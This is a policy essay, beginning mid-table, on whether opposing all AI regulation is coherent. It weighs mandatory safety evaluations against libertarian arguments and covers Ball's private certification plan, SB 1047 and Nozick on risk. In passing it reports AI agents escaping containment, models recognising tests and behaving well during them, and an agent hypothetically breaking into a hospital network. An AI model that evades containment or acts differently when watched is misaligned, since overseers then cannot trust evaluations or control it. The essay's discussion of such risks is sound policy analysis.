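| Thierer | State rules on frontier models; European-style rules made in advance | More authority and money for federal bodies, including CAISI, to oversee frontier safety |
| Communications of the ACM | Precaution as the default | Narrow legal measures for hard problems |
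| Chilson | Government approval before release | Voluntary testing, standards, early access for network defenders |
| Lyons | Mandatory government vetting | Lawsuits and companies' own testing |
| Abbott | Comprehensive federal regulation for now | Existing law; possible later rules |
| Tabarrok | More government influence over AI development | Admits that some rules on misuse could be reasonable |
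| 1a3orn | Heavy rules adopted without weighing their costs | No general position against all rules |
| Howard | Licensing and controls on development | Disclosure duties, rules for high-risk uses, audits before AI runs sensitive infrastructure |

Lyons, Chilson and Tabarrok come closest to rejecting every new duty on developers, since they propose none. Thierer is probably the best-known advocate of leaving technology alone, but he told Congress it could give CAISI more authority over frontier models, which might well include the power to require tests. Howard would require advance audits for some uses. Someone who opposes all new AI regulation can use these writers' arguments but goes further than several of them do.

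### The facts the case depends on

Apart from the free-speech objection, which is for the courts, the case against new rules depends on claims that could turn out to be false:

- Evaluators can't reliably identify dangerous abilities before release, or can't do it well enough to justify making developers wait.
- The benefits lost to a testing requirement, including slower competition and innovation, are larger than the harm it prevents. The drug studies make this plausible for open-ended approval. They don't measure a short test with a deadline.
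- Existing law, together with companies' concern for their reputations, gives developers enough reason to prevent even disasters that cost more than they could ever pay.
- Safety rules would slow American developers more than Chinese ones, by enough to affect who leads.
- A legal duty would displace better safety work or strengthen the wrong people, and Congress couldn't avoid this by writing it narrowly.

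## The case for requiring safety evaluations and little else

Some people accept nearly every argument against regulating AI but still want one exception. The best known is Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, he spent five months in the White House, where he was the main staff writer of President Trump's AI Action Plan. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* treats him as the leading example of the trouble AI causes for free-market thinkers on the American right.

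In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball writes that he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". He rejects new laws on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and addiction, rules against misinformation, taxes meant to protect jobs, and pauses in development. He expects existing law, and businesses working things out for themselves, to settle most everyday problems, though he thinks much of that law is terrible and would happily delete some of it. He makes an exception for catastrophic risk, by which he means extreme damage caused by people misusing an advanced system, such as a cyberattack on hospitals or power plants. He doubts that AI itself will try to kill or enslave anyone, and his case doesn't depend on that happening.

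### Three reasons for an exception

Ball's first reason is that large-scale death and destruction are very bad. This matters because permissionless innovation relies on people learning from harm as it appears, which works when a chatbot gives poor tax advice but would be terrible if a model shut down a power grid.

Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* (2023) summarises the critics' view by comparing AI to a newly invented hammer. Instead of licensing buyers, a sensible government would let anyone own a hammer and punish assault. This works because most people don't hit each other with hammers and the police can deal with those who do. If a single user could cause billions of dollars of damage, the honesty of all the others would offer little protection.

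Ball's second reason is that national defence is one of the main purposes of a state, which even most libertarians accept. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock similarly argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on AI governance, that although it is easy to criticise the overregulation of nuclear power plants, hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a government can't defend its citizens well enough by catching attackers and protecting power plants while asking nothing of developers. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to chase each one at the taxpayer's expense, while the developer would have little obligation to prevent the next 10,000. Only the developer can take primary responsibility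 for some precautions, such as checking the training data for security problems or making the model harder to trick.

The third reason is economic. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it has too little reason to prevent damage far beyond that. Most of the cost would fall on outsiders, which many supporters of free markets accept as grounds for government action. (Ball also thinks the security agencies will step in whatever libertarians want, and that they should shape the intervention while they can.)

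All this justifies doing something about catastrophic misuse, but the case for requiring evaluations in particular needs a further argument. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a reply to another of Ball's posts, Stout (2026) accepts that AI is risky and asks exactly where the risk lies and whether a proposed rule targets that point. Ball himself wants private institutions to stand between the government and the developers, and doesn't ask the government to test every model.

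### Why a test is the natural minimum

That argument is mainly about information. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and even they often don't know what a model can do until somebody tries it. Several other groups could use the answer:

- **Buyers.** A hospital can't easily check whether an outsider could turn its new AI agent against its own network.
- **Insurers.** To price a policy, an insurer needs some idea of how likely a disaster is and how large it could be.
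- **Courts.** Negligence cases often turn on whether the harm was foreseeable. As Ball points out, almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable in some sense. A dated record showing that the developer's own model could break into corporate networks would give a judge something firmer.
- **Governments.** Ball estimated in 2025 that an ability available only at high cost would become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. Testing today's best model therefore gives officials a preview of what many more people, including criminals, will soon be able to do.

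Not everyone who uses evaluation results needs the same information, and publishing the details of a successful attack would also help attackers. Winter and Bullock distinguish between transparency requirements, which make companies publish information, and reporting requirements, which make them send it privately to an agency. A testing law could require both a public summary and a confidential report.

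The information argument appeals to some Republicans. In June 2026, Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a bill that would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous abilities, stolen weights and attempts to evade human control within seven days of discovering them. A supporter quoted in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* said it would give the government "a reliable window" without dictating how companies innovate. But a developer that never looks for dangerous abilities has none to report, a gap that mandatory testing would close.

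A test also leaves the design of the model to its developer. A law requiring a particular filter or training method might be out of date within a year, but a requirement to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon can stay the same while the methods change. Developers will design models to pass any test that matters, but they have much less reason to do so if they can release the model whatever the result. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026) notes that required testing would give officials early warning, but could also let them decide which models to withhold, perhaps for reasons they don't disclose. People who distrust government can therefore support required testing while opposing any power to block a release.

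Another attraction is that the duty can apply to very few companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. A serious evaluation takes much more work than an email, but a similar number of companies would have to do one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would define the group by the size of the developer instead of by the model. Ball argues that a fixed threshold for models gradually catches smaller firms, because today's frontier model is ordinary in a few years. Ball also says that developers change their models' weights almost weekly. Those changes complicate a pre-deployment test, because it isn't obvious which of them should trigger a new one.

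Finally, Congress can repeal a testing duty if the tests find nothing worrying. It probably won't do so unprompted, so an expiry date would help. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended its preemption of state laws after three years. A testing duty could have a similar clause.

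### Testing or pausing

Some critics of the AI industry would rather stop companies from training larger models. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, argued in an online debate that this was the worst kind of delay. He said a delay's value depends on how much good safety research gets done during it, and that researchers learn more by working with systems close to the dangerous ones. If chip production had been halted for a year in 2003, AI would have been delayed, but almost nobody would have learned how to make it safe.

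A pause on large training runs has similar problems. Algorithms would keep improving during the pause, but researchers couldn't study models that nobody had trained. Companies might also stockpile computing power and start their biggest runs on the day the pause ends, which could make progress more sudden. Barnett thought that delaying release by requiring safety evaluations might be more productive, since people could study the trained model before its release.

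He offered this as a possibility, and it depends on researchers using the time. A month's delay has some value if testers probe the model and engineers fix what they find, but not if the model sits in a queue at an understaffed agency. The argument also assumes that a finished model does no harm before release, which is doubtful for agents that the developer already runs.

### Building capacity while committing to little

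Winter and Bullock assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will do. They also assume that governments will have to oversee a technology with such large military uses, and that building a competent agency takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend freely on developing the ability to write good ones.

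*Radical Optionality* proposes reporting duties, audits, protection for whistleblowers, better pay for government experts, and a permanent legal basis and more money for CAISI, the federal body that tests models. It opposes an FDA-style licensing system. The project's website, which has the same name, lists both voluntary and mandatory testing before release.

Requiring safety evaluations ought to appeal to people who think officials usually write bad rules. One reason is that officials often don't understand the technology. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 law on home audio taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They also expect an agency that first examines an advanced model in an emergency to act more harshly than one with years of practice. On this view, evaluations are useful even if they find nothing, because agency staff learn how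 to do them.

The argument about cost is less convincing. It rests on the claim that a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify a measure's expense, even with a 95% chance that the money is wasted. This reasoning could justify almost any public spending on AI, including spending that makes things worse. It also works only for taxpayers' money, because a bigger public budget doesn't replace good safety researchers if a test takes them away from better work. Winter and Bullock agree that costs to innovation are the ones to watch, but expect them to be negligible if the rules are well designed.

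They take the danger of giving officials new powers more seriously. They rely on Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies, and they leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, partly because of the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. Supervision is a rather weak safeguard, since the White House may be the one abusing a power. Limiting the powers is a better one, because an agency that can only test and report has much less power to abuse.

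The most immediate problem is CAISI's capacity. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small to assess models systematically. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains why the funding matters. Under the framework it examines, CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block it, and the developer may proceed if CAISI misses a deadline. Without enough testers, CAISI would miss deadlines and developers could release models that it hadn't finished evaluating.

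### Ball's plan for private certification

Ball would give most of the work to private organisations. In his 2025 plan, a government commission licenses several private bodies that each write their own safety standards. A developer can choose one of these bodies, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. Nobody can then sue the certified developer in tort (the law of wrongful injury) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and it remains liable for harm from its own use of a model.

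He prefers this to a single regulator partly because of who would lobby it. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, all of whom have influence in Washington. With one agency in charge, each group would know where to go to have AI products restricted. Competing private bodies could also try different methods, hire more easily, and keep costs down because developers could switch to a competitor.

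Developers may choose the most lenient certifying body. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a good reason to avoid a lax body that their reckless competitors also use. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. The commission might hesitate to use it because it would punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

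The legal protection has another drawback. Ball's economic argument for regulation is that the threat of a lawsuit can't fully deter a disaster too large for the company to pay for. But it could deter many serious harms that are smaller than that. A complete exemption gives up this deterrent in return for an audit of unknown quality. Ball does offer a variant that limits the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. The largest developers could then still be sued for harms above the limit that they could afford to pay for.

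The scheme is optional, so it isn't a testing requirement, and a developer that preferred to risk lawsuits could ignore it. Winter and Bullock like the idea of private verifiers but point out that the scheme still needs a competent government office to license them, and that only a government can compel a company that refuses to take part. Anton Leicht, a policy writer who shares Ball's market-driven vision, questions in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* how the scheme would handle transformative AI and a situation in which national security takes over.

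Ball's more recent proposal is closer to the bills in Congress. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he argued in June 2026 that the administration's voluntary tests had become an approval system in practice, with no clear standard for passing. He proposed that government-certified auditors instead check whether each developer follows its own published safety framework.

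### Why Gottheimer wants government testers

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, thinks neither voluntary tests nor private testers can replace a government review. According to MeriTalk, he said at an event on 17 November that outside organisations can help developers but lack the necessary capacity and security clearances.

The point about clearances is strong for some threats. To judge whether a model's instructions would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know what correct instructions look like, and governments keep much of that information secret. The point is weaker for ordinary hacking, which private evaluators can test on a simulated network. The government has the same problem with capacity. A law could have cleared officials test for weapons risks and private evaluators do most of the other testing.

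Gottheimer's bill goes well beyond testing, because it generally makes a model's release depend on the government's recommendations. He says the bill isn't about "stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Someone can accept his argument for government testers without accepting that condition on release.

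### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024, California came close to enacting a law of this kind. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill changed a lot as it went through the legislature, and some people disagreed about it because they had read different drafts.

Ball attacked an early draft of the bill in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes weekly reviews of AI news, had defended the bill and denied that it required precautions before training. Ball quoted the clause that did require them. Unless a developer could determine in advance that its model would be safe, the developer had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down and follow official guidance before starting to train it.

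Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was sceptical at first but changed his mind after reading Mowshowitz. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, he described three main duties for developers: keep the model secure, be able to shut down their own copies, and test whether it could help create weapons of mass destruction or cause more than $500 million in damage through a cyberattack or a crime of its own. If it could, the developer had to show that its safeguards would prevent this. Alexander guessed that testing would add less than 1% to the cost of training, and noted that every large developer except Meta already did something similar. He too thought the rule against training a model that might prove unsafe needed clarifying, because you can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

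The two also interpreted the penalties differently. Ball warned that a developer who wrongly certified a model as safe risked four years in prison for perjury, although he noted that perjury usually requires a knowing lie. Alexander, a doctor, replied that he signs medical forms under penalty of perjury all the time and doesn't go to jail for a mistaken diagnosis. Alexander's argument was stronger on this point, but Ball was more convincing about enforcement. When Mowshowitz said that officials don't enforce laws to the letter, Ball asked who would then decide how to enforce them, and pointed out that even a successful defence in court can ruin a young company.

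Their deepest disagreement was about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Ball feared that the bill would make it impractical to release new ones. Alexander thought developers could still release weak models. He agreed that the law would eventually stop them from releasing models that could help build a nuclear weapon, because users could train the safeguards away, but he thought this outcome sounded good.

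The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just finished two years at OpenAI, backed a later and milder version. In *In Support of SB 1047*, he wrote that it "does remarkably little". Developers spending more than $100 million on a model would have to notify the government and submit a safety plan. Employees who raised concerns would have legal protection, and a company that failed to take reasonable precautions could be sued if its model caused a catastrophe. Aaronson argued that people who think AI can't cause serious harm shouldn't object to liability for it.

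Readers of Aaronson's post raised two good objections. One was that the bill made the original developer guard against versions that others made with up to $10 million of further training, even though nobody could test those versions in advance. Aaronson answered that removing this duty would make the bill largely ineffective, since retraining easily removes safeguards. The other was that companies would copy each other's safety plans, because doing what everyone else does is a good defence in court. Every developer would then share any flaw in the plan. A single official set of evaluations could create the same problem.

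The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten's history of the campaign. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI supported the final version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

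Alexander doubted that anyone believed this. Yet months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock think this would have made the bill's $100 million threshold more or less obsolete. The example shows how quickly a narrow law can fail to cover the models it was written for, though it doesn't prove that cheap models are dangerous.

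In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball welcomed the veto because he thought the bill did far too much at once. Besides the safety duties, it covered identity checks on data-centre customers, a new auditing industry and a public computing cluster. He suggested separate measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. The following year's SB 53 dealt mainly with disclosure rather than precautions. It also protected some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it didn't require outside audits.

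### What supporters have to show

To overcome a presumption against regulation, supporters of mandatory evaluations have to show that a required test would change what somebody does. A developer might delay a release, a utility might fix its network, or an insurer might refuse a policy. If everyone would have acted the same way without the results, the test added expense without any benefit.

Alexander's point about existing practice therefore helps supporters less than it seems to. If the large developers already run good tests, a requirement would add little to their burden but also change little. The law is useful only if it reaches a developer that wouldn't test, stops one from cutting corners under competitive pressure, or gets results to people who wouldn't otherwise see them. Supporters also need tests that find real dangers without constant false alarms, and enough competent people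 to run them.

Others think even a successful narrow law would leave out the most important things. Sexton compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the United States vets before they reach the public, and wants mandatory vetting for the most powerful models too. People who share this view think testing isn't enough if a developer can still release a model after a test finds a serious danger.

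A test before release may also come too late, because companies use powerful models internally long before the public does. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that such tests have several weaknesses and that rules should cover earlier stages of development. After a series of cases in which AI agents escaped containment, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reporting with power to investigate, more visibility into internal use, and a government ready to respond.

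Ball focuses on human misuse and leaves out the people who most fear AI itself. They worry that a system clever enough to escape human control could also behave well during a test. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* describes a 2026 international report warning that models increasingly recognise when people are studying them. Some libertarians with this fear would therefore accept a much more intrusive measure, such as a halt to large training runs, to allow more time for technical research. Aaronson thought laws like SB 1047 would help most if the dangers grew gradually enough for governments to respond. He wrote that the bill might look like tissue paper in front of a tank to someone expecting a sudden leap to superintelligence.

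## Whether opposing all AI regulation is a coherent default

A default is what someone does before looking at the details of a case. Opposing all AI regulation can be a default in at least three senses, and people who hold the position often don't say which they mean.

Opposition to all AI regulation may be an absolute principle that the government has no right to impose such rules, however much good they would do. It may be a presumption that a new rule is unjustified until its supporters show that its benefits exceed its costs. Or it may be a rule of thumb, adopted because people judge individual rules so badly that they would do better to reject them all. Proof that a required test had prevented a major cyberattack would be irrelevant to the principle but would count directly against the presumption. It would undermine the rule of thumb only if people could reliably identify such tests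 beforehand.

"All regulation" is ambiguous too. Willems points out in *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice* that a law about AI can remove burdens as well as add them. Congress could protect developers from some lawsuits over misuse, much as Section 230 protects websites from many claims over what their users post. Someone who opposed every AI law would have to oppose that one, even though it would leave developers freer. Most opponents presumably mean laws that add duties, as a testing mandate would.

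### The absolute principle

Libertarians have the best-developed theory of why good results don't justify coercion. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treats rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever the benefit to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates this with a man who can prevent three murders only by killing an innocent fourth person, which Nozick's view forbids.

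The people whom an AI model might hurt have rights, as do its developers. The developers' rights therefore don't by themselves show that the government can't restrict developers for the public's benefit. A theory of rights also needs a limit on how much risk one person may impose on another, and Nozick found this limit very difficult to settle.

#### Nozick on risk, prohibition and compensation

Nozick describes a person's rights as a boundary, and asks what others may do about an act that would cross it without that person's consent. They could forbid the act, which means punishing whoever does it as well as making him pay for the damage. Or they could allow it as long as he compensates the victim fully, leaving her no worse off than if he hadn't done it.

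Compensation alone often fails to deter people, because some of them get away with it. Let G be what a wrongdoer gains and p the chance that the authorities catch him. If they do, he pays compensation (C), suffers the personal costs of arrest and trial (D), and covers the expense of catching and trying him (E). The threat is too weak when

p(C + D + E) < (1 − p)G

With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, his total costs would have to be at least nine times his gain.

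Nozick also argues for forbidding some acts because people would fear them even if victims were compensated. If a stranger told you he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month afraid, even if $2,000 fully covered the injury. If the law allowed this, everyone would be afraid, and nobody would compensate the people who weren't injured for their fear. Nozick adds that money can't make up for some injuries, and that the person who causes an injury may not have enough to pay for it.

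Yet he doesn't want to forbid every act that might cross a boundary. Under such a ban, people would live in fear of punishment for accidents, and society would lose many valuable activities. It is also often impossible to get consent beforehand, because nobody knows who the victim will be. A railway may expose a bystander to as much danger as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, but a society might reasonably allow the railway and forbid the game.

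For acts that only risk harm, Nozick lists three policies:

- Forbid the act, even if it turns out to hurt nobody.
- Allow it if the person compensates those who actually get hurt.
- Allow it if the person compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, hurt or not.

Nozick can't find a principled way to decide which risks are too large. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates rights, so it has no minimum harm from which to derive a threshold of expected harm (the probability times the damage) above which a risk violates someone's rights. Nozick concedes that nobody had produced a satisfactory theory.

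Nozick offers a principle for some cases. People who forbid an act that only might harm them must compensate anyone whom the ban puts at a special disadvantage. His example is an epileptic who wants to drive. Almost everyone drives, and life without a car is hard, so those who gain safety from the ban should help pay for taxis. He doesn't extend this to a manufacturer who wants to use an efficient but very dangerous process. The neighbours may stop the manufacturer without paying for the lost profit, as long as he has other profitable ways to work.

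*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* doesn't discuss anything like AI, but a frontier developer resembles the manufacturer much more than the epileptic. The developer can keep selling its existing models while testers examine the new one. Nozick also worries that a particular epileptic might have driven all his life without an accident, and asks why he should bear the whole burden of our inability to know that. Testing reduces this kind of uncertainty about a model. On Nozick's own terms, requiring a developer to test a model is therefore easier to defend than banning a whole class of models.

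#### What a total ban on safety rules would need

A libertarian who rejects every safety rule needs another premise besides the claim that people have rights. That premise might be that a risk violates no one's rights until someone gets hurt. But then no one would have the right to stop a stranger from playing Russian roulette on you until the gun went off.

He might instead assume that developers can compensate everyone their models hurt. In Hyperdimensional, Ball gives the example of a $5 trillion cyberattack carried out with a model from a company worth $800 billion. The victims would recover at most about a sixth of their losses.

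A more plausible premise, close to Howard's view of general-purpose tools, is that when a criminal misuses a model, only the criminal violates anyone's rights. But if a developer's own agent breaks into a hospital's network during a training run, there may be no criminal user to blame. Existing law doesn't excuse every supplier either. Willems cites *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, in which a federal appeals court let victims' claims proceed against the publisher of a murder manual. The publisher had conceded, very unusually, that it intended to help murderers, so the case offers little guidance on a developer that tries to prevent misuse.

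An opponent of all AI regulation might instead deny that any state is legitimate. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's defence of a minimal state fails at every step. If no state is legitimate, then AI regulation is illegitimate, but so are the government courts and fraud laws that opponents of AI regulation usually want to rely on. Anarchists who want people to hire private protection agencies would still have to decide which risks those agencies would be allowed to stop.

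A strict libertarian could also reject Nozick's chapter on risk as too lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the chapter treats a right mostly as a claim to compensation, whereas later in the book an owner may refuse an intrusion however much the intruder offers to pay. If people can refuse a risk outright, a developer will find it even harder to justify exposing millions of them to it without asking. Nozick also left open whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

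The principle works much better against rules that protect adults from themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* notes that Nozick would have opposed laws requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets. For the same reason, he would probably have opposed a law stopping adults from talking to a companion chatbot. But someone whose electricity fails because a stranger misused a model did not choose to take that risk.

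#### What Hayek and Friedman allowed

In *The Road to Serfdom*, the economist Friedrich Hayek defended general rules that people know in advance. Such rules set out how the state will act in typical situations or require people to behave in a certain way, so people can plan around them. Makovi, in *The Freedom of the Prices*, thinks this idea has implications for command-and-control regulation, in which the government tells firms what to do. By Hayek's standard, a published duty to test every model above a known threshold is much better than an official deciding case by case what to allow. A voluntary system without a clear passing standard may be worse than either.

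Hayek also thought that protecting people from severe hardship should be a main goal of policy, as long as the state did so outside the market. He reasoned that most people will accept the risks of freedom only while those risks aren't too great. He was writing about incomes, so his argument doesn't by itself justify AI testing, but it shows that he didn't regard all public protection as an attack on freedom.

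In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Milton Friedman (1962) accepted government action to address what he called neighbourhood effects, which are harms or benefits to outsiders that nobody can practically charge for, such as the pollution of a stream. He said his principles offered "no hard and fast line" for when the government should act. He wanted to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each proposal, always counting the threat to freedom as a serious disadvantage.

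None of these writers supports the claim that the government may never make a safety rule. Friedman in particular was defending a presumption.

### The presumption

Friedman had good reasons for putting the burden of proof on the government. Officials find it as hard as private parties do to identify everyone a polluter harms and to measure the harm. When they step in, they also impose new costs on people they don't compensate. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attitude in American policy since the 1970s, with markets as the default and regulation as a correction.

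Friedman thought the loss of freedom from a new government intervention should count for less when existing intervention is minor, and for more when government has become "overgrown". Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a testing bill, including how many attacks it would prevent, and still disagree about whether to pass it because they disagree about the size of government in general.

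#### Libertarians who want AI regulation

A presumption against regulation that rests on its usual effects is weaker when those effects are welcome. One libertarian who fears human extinction from AI made this point in a LessWrong essay to explain why some libertarians support regulating it. People who oppose regulation because it violates personal sovereignty will oppose it whatever its results. But many others oppose it because it slows technology and growth, which are normally good for people. If you expect one technology to kill everyone within a few decades, you want it to slow down. You can support regulating it without trusting officials more than before, because you already believed that they slow things down.

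The author doesn't expect government-mandated evaluations to catch a hostile superintelligence, and the aim is to buy time for technical research. The essay therefore makes a much stronger case for delay than for testing, and Ball, who opposes pauses, couldn't accept it unchanged. He bases his exception on the size of the stakes.

According to the essay, two kinds of reply would address its argument. One is that extinction is less likely than these libertarians believe, so the government could still make the danger much greater. The other is that government action would probably shorten the time available, or make the technical problem harder, by enough to lower humanity's overall chance of survival.

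Regulating AI could be worthwhile even if governments usually make things worse. Suppose humanity has a 2% chance of surviving, and a rule would cut this to zero nine times out of ten but raise it to 30% the tenth time. The average chance of survival would rise to 3%, so the rule would be worth trying. But if the chance of survival were 50% to begin with, the same gamble would lower it to 3%. Someone who opposes other regulation but makes an exception for AI on these grounds therefore has to be very pessimistic about AI.

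The essay is less convincing when it dismisses worries about authoritarian rule, centralised power and China, as an example in its own footnote shows. In that example, without government action, there is a 90% chance that AI destroys humanity and a 10% chance of a good future run by technology executives. Government action doubles the chance of solving the technical problem to 20%, but three-quarters of those successes end in dictatorship, so the chance of a good future falls from 10% to 5%. A commenter made the related point that concentrated power would be a much more obvious danger if AI reached the level of the greatest human scientists and then stagnated.

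Some libertarians have come to support regulating AI, but that doesn't prove much either. Another commenter observed that someone who hates regulation in general will support it for AI only if he is unusually pessimistic about AI. These people show that making an exception for AI is consistent with libertarian values, but their pessimism could still be wrong.

### The rule of thumb

A judgment about whether an AI rule would do more good than harm is only as reliable as the person making it. Someone might accept that a few rules would do good and still oppose all of them because he doesn't trust himself, or Congress, to identify which ones.

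One reason to oppose AI regulation by default is that people judge new technology with a bias. According to Communications of the ACM, they find it easy to imagine how it could go wrong and much harder to imagine its benefits. Carvão and colleagues summarise a 1990 article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who noted that regulation often tries to correct people's biases although regulators have biases of their own. They overreact to some dangers and neglect others. Biased judgement can therefore also lead people to reject a rule they need.

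Another reason is special pleading, since almost any industry can seem exceptional to those who study it. Friedman complained that people had used neighbourhood effects to justify "almost every conceivable intervention". Each request for an exception may sound reasonable by itself, but granting every reasonable one leads to a great deal of regulation.

Regulation can also outlast its purpose. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to protect the public from railway monopolies. Once trucks and aircraft competed with the railways, Friedman wrote, the commission had little reason to exist. It stayed open and protected railways from truckers, and later existing trucking companies from new ones. Someone who expects the same of AI regulation will be reluctant to accept even a good first rule.

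The rule of thumb can be right even if you are a fairly good judge of rules. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 10 of 100 proposed rules would do good and 90 would do harm, and that you approve 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. You would then approve 8 good rules and 27 bad ones. Refusing all 100 would be better unless the average good rule helped more than about 3.4 times as much as the average bad one hurt (27 ÷ 8). Refusing every rule might well be a sensible policy for most kinds of regulation.

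If one good rule prevents an enormous disaster, that success could outweigh 27 ordinary mistakes. So the rule of thumb is most reliable when the possible gains and losses are roughly similar in size, and least reliable for rare catastrophes. You might also be able to improve your judgement in one narrow area, even if you remain a poor judge of regulation in general.

#### What should count as an exception

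A rule of thumb needs exceptions, but they have to be hard for every lobbyist to claim. Vague ones such as "important technologies" would let everything in. The arguments above suggest a stricter test:

- The harm would fall largely on people who never chose the product.
- It would be too large to compensate, or impossible to undo.
- Somebody has demonstrated the dangerous ability in a test or a real incident, and hasn't just imagined it.
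- The rule would cost little in comparison, and would expire unless Congress renewed it.

Mandatory testing for serious cyberattack capabilities could plausibly pass this test, because developers have already found models that can carry out parts of such attacks. A law against misleading chatbots would fail it, since the damage is usually limited and courts can address it afterward. Testing for a hostile superintelligence is a harder case. It would meet the first two conditions better than anything else, but people disagree about whether experiments with current models demonstrate the danger, and waiting for a complete demonstration might mean acting too late.

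Even the essay in Communications of the ACM allows an exception of this kind, for applications that pose "true and immediate threats to society", such as killer robots and "other existential threats". It says these need more serious consideration and potential control. Anyone who relies on that essay for a default of permissionless innovation should probably accept its exceptions too.

### Sunstein's objection to precaution, turned around

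The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence for the harm is weak. Sunstein's best-known objection is that every option, including doing nothing, might cause serious harm, so the principle forbids them all and gives no guidance. It seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

Drug approval is an example, since both approving a drug and delaying it can lead to deaths. The essay in Communications of the ACM claims that the FDA's delay in approving misoprostol, a drug for stomach ulcers, caused as many as 15,000 deaths. A regulator following the rule "when in doubt, don't" could neither approve the drug nor withhold it.

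Opponents of AI regulation often argue that precaution also harms people, and they are right. But some of them rely on precaution themselves. Someone who opposes every AI law because any law might have terrible, unforeseen consequences is applying the precautionary principle to legislation. Having no law might also have terrible consequences, so his reasoning forbids that too. He avoids the contradiction only by ignoring the risks of having no law.

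Other versions of the default avoid the objection. Someone who says that regulation usually does more harm than good is making a claim about probabilities, which may be false but doesn't forbid every option. They only have to count the harm from not regulating as carefully as the harm from regulating.

The absolute principle avoids this problem in a different way. If rights forbid the government to coerce developers but don't oblige it to prevent every disaster, then refusing to regulate is always permissible, so the principle does give guidance. But it relies on a difference in kind between harm the government causes and harm it fails to prevent, which someone who thinks both matter will find hard to accept after a catastrophe.

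Opponents can also argue that regulating by mistake is harder to correct than waiting by mistake, because Congress can always pass a law later, whereas laws tend to stay once passed. This is a good reason to wait in ordinary cases, but a catastrophe may be even harder to undo than a statute. Waiting can also make a technology harder to control, a problem Carvão and colleagues describe as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is established and hard to change. Waiting therefore has its own risks, as does acting early on a bad guess.

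### A worked example

Take a testing rule that costs developers and the government $2 billion a year. Each year it also has a 30% chance of misfiring, perhaps by keeping a useful model off the market, at a cost of $10 billion. Its expected yearly cost is

$2 billion + 0.3 × $10 billion = $5 billion

Now suppose that the disaster it might prevent would cost $1 trillion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of that disaster by

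$5 billion ÷ $1,000 billion = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points

Lowering the probability from 2% to 1.4% would justify the rule, but lowering it only to 1.6% would not. These figures are all invented, but they show which facts the dispute depends on.

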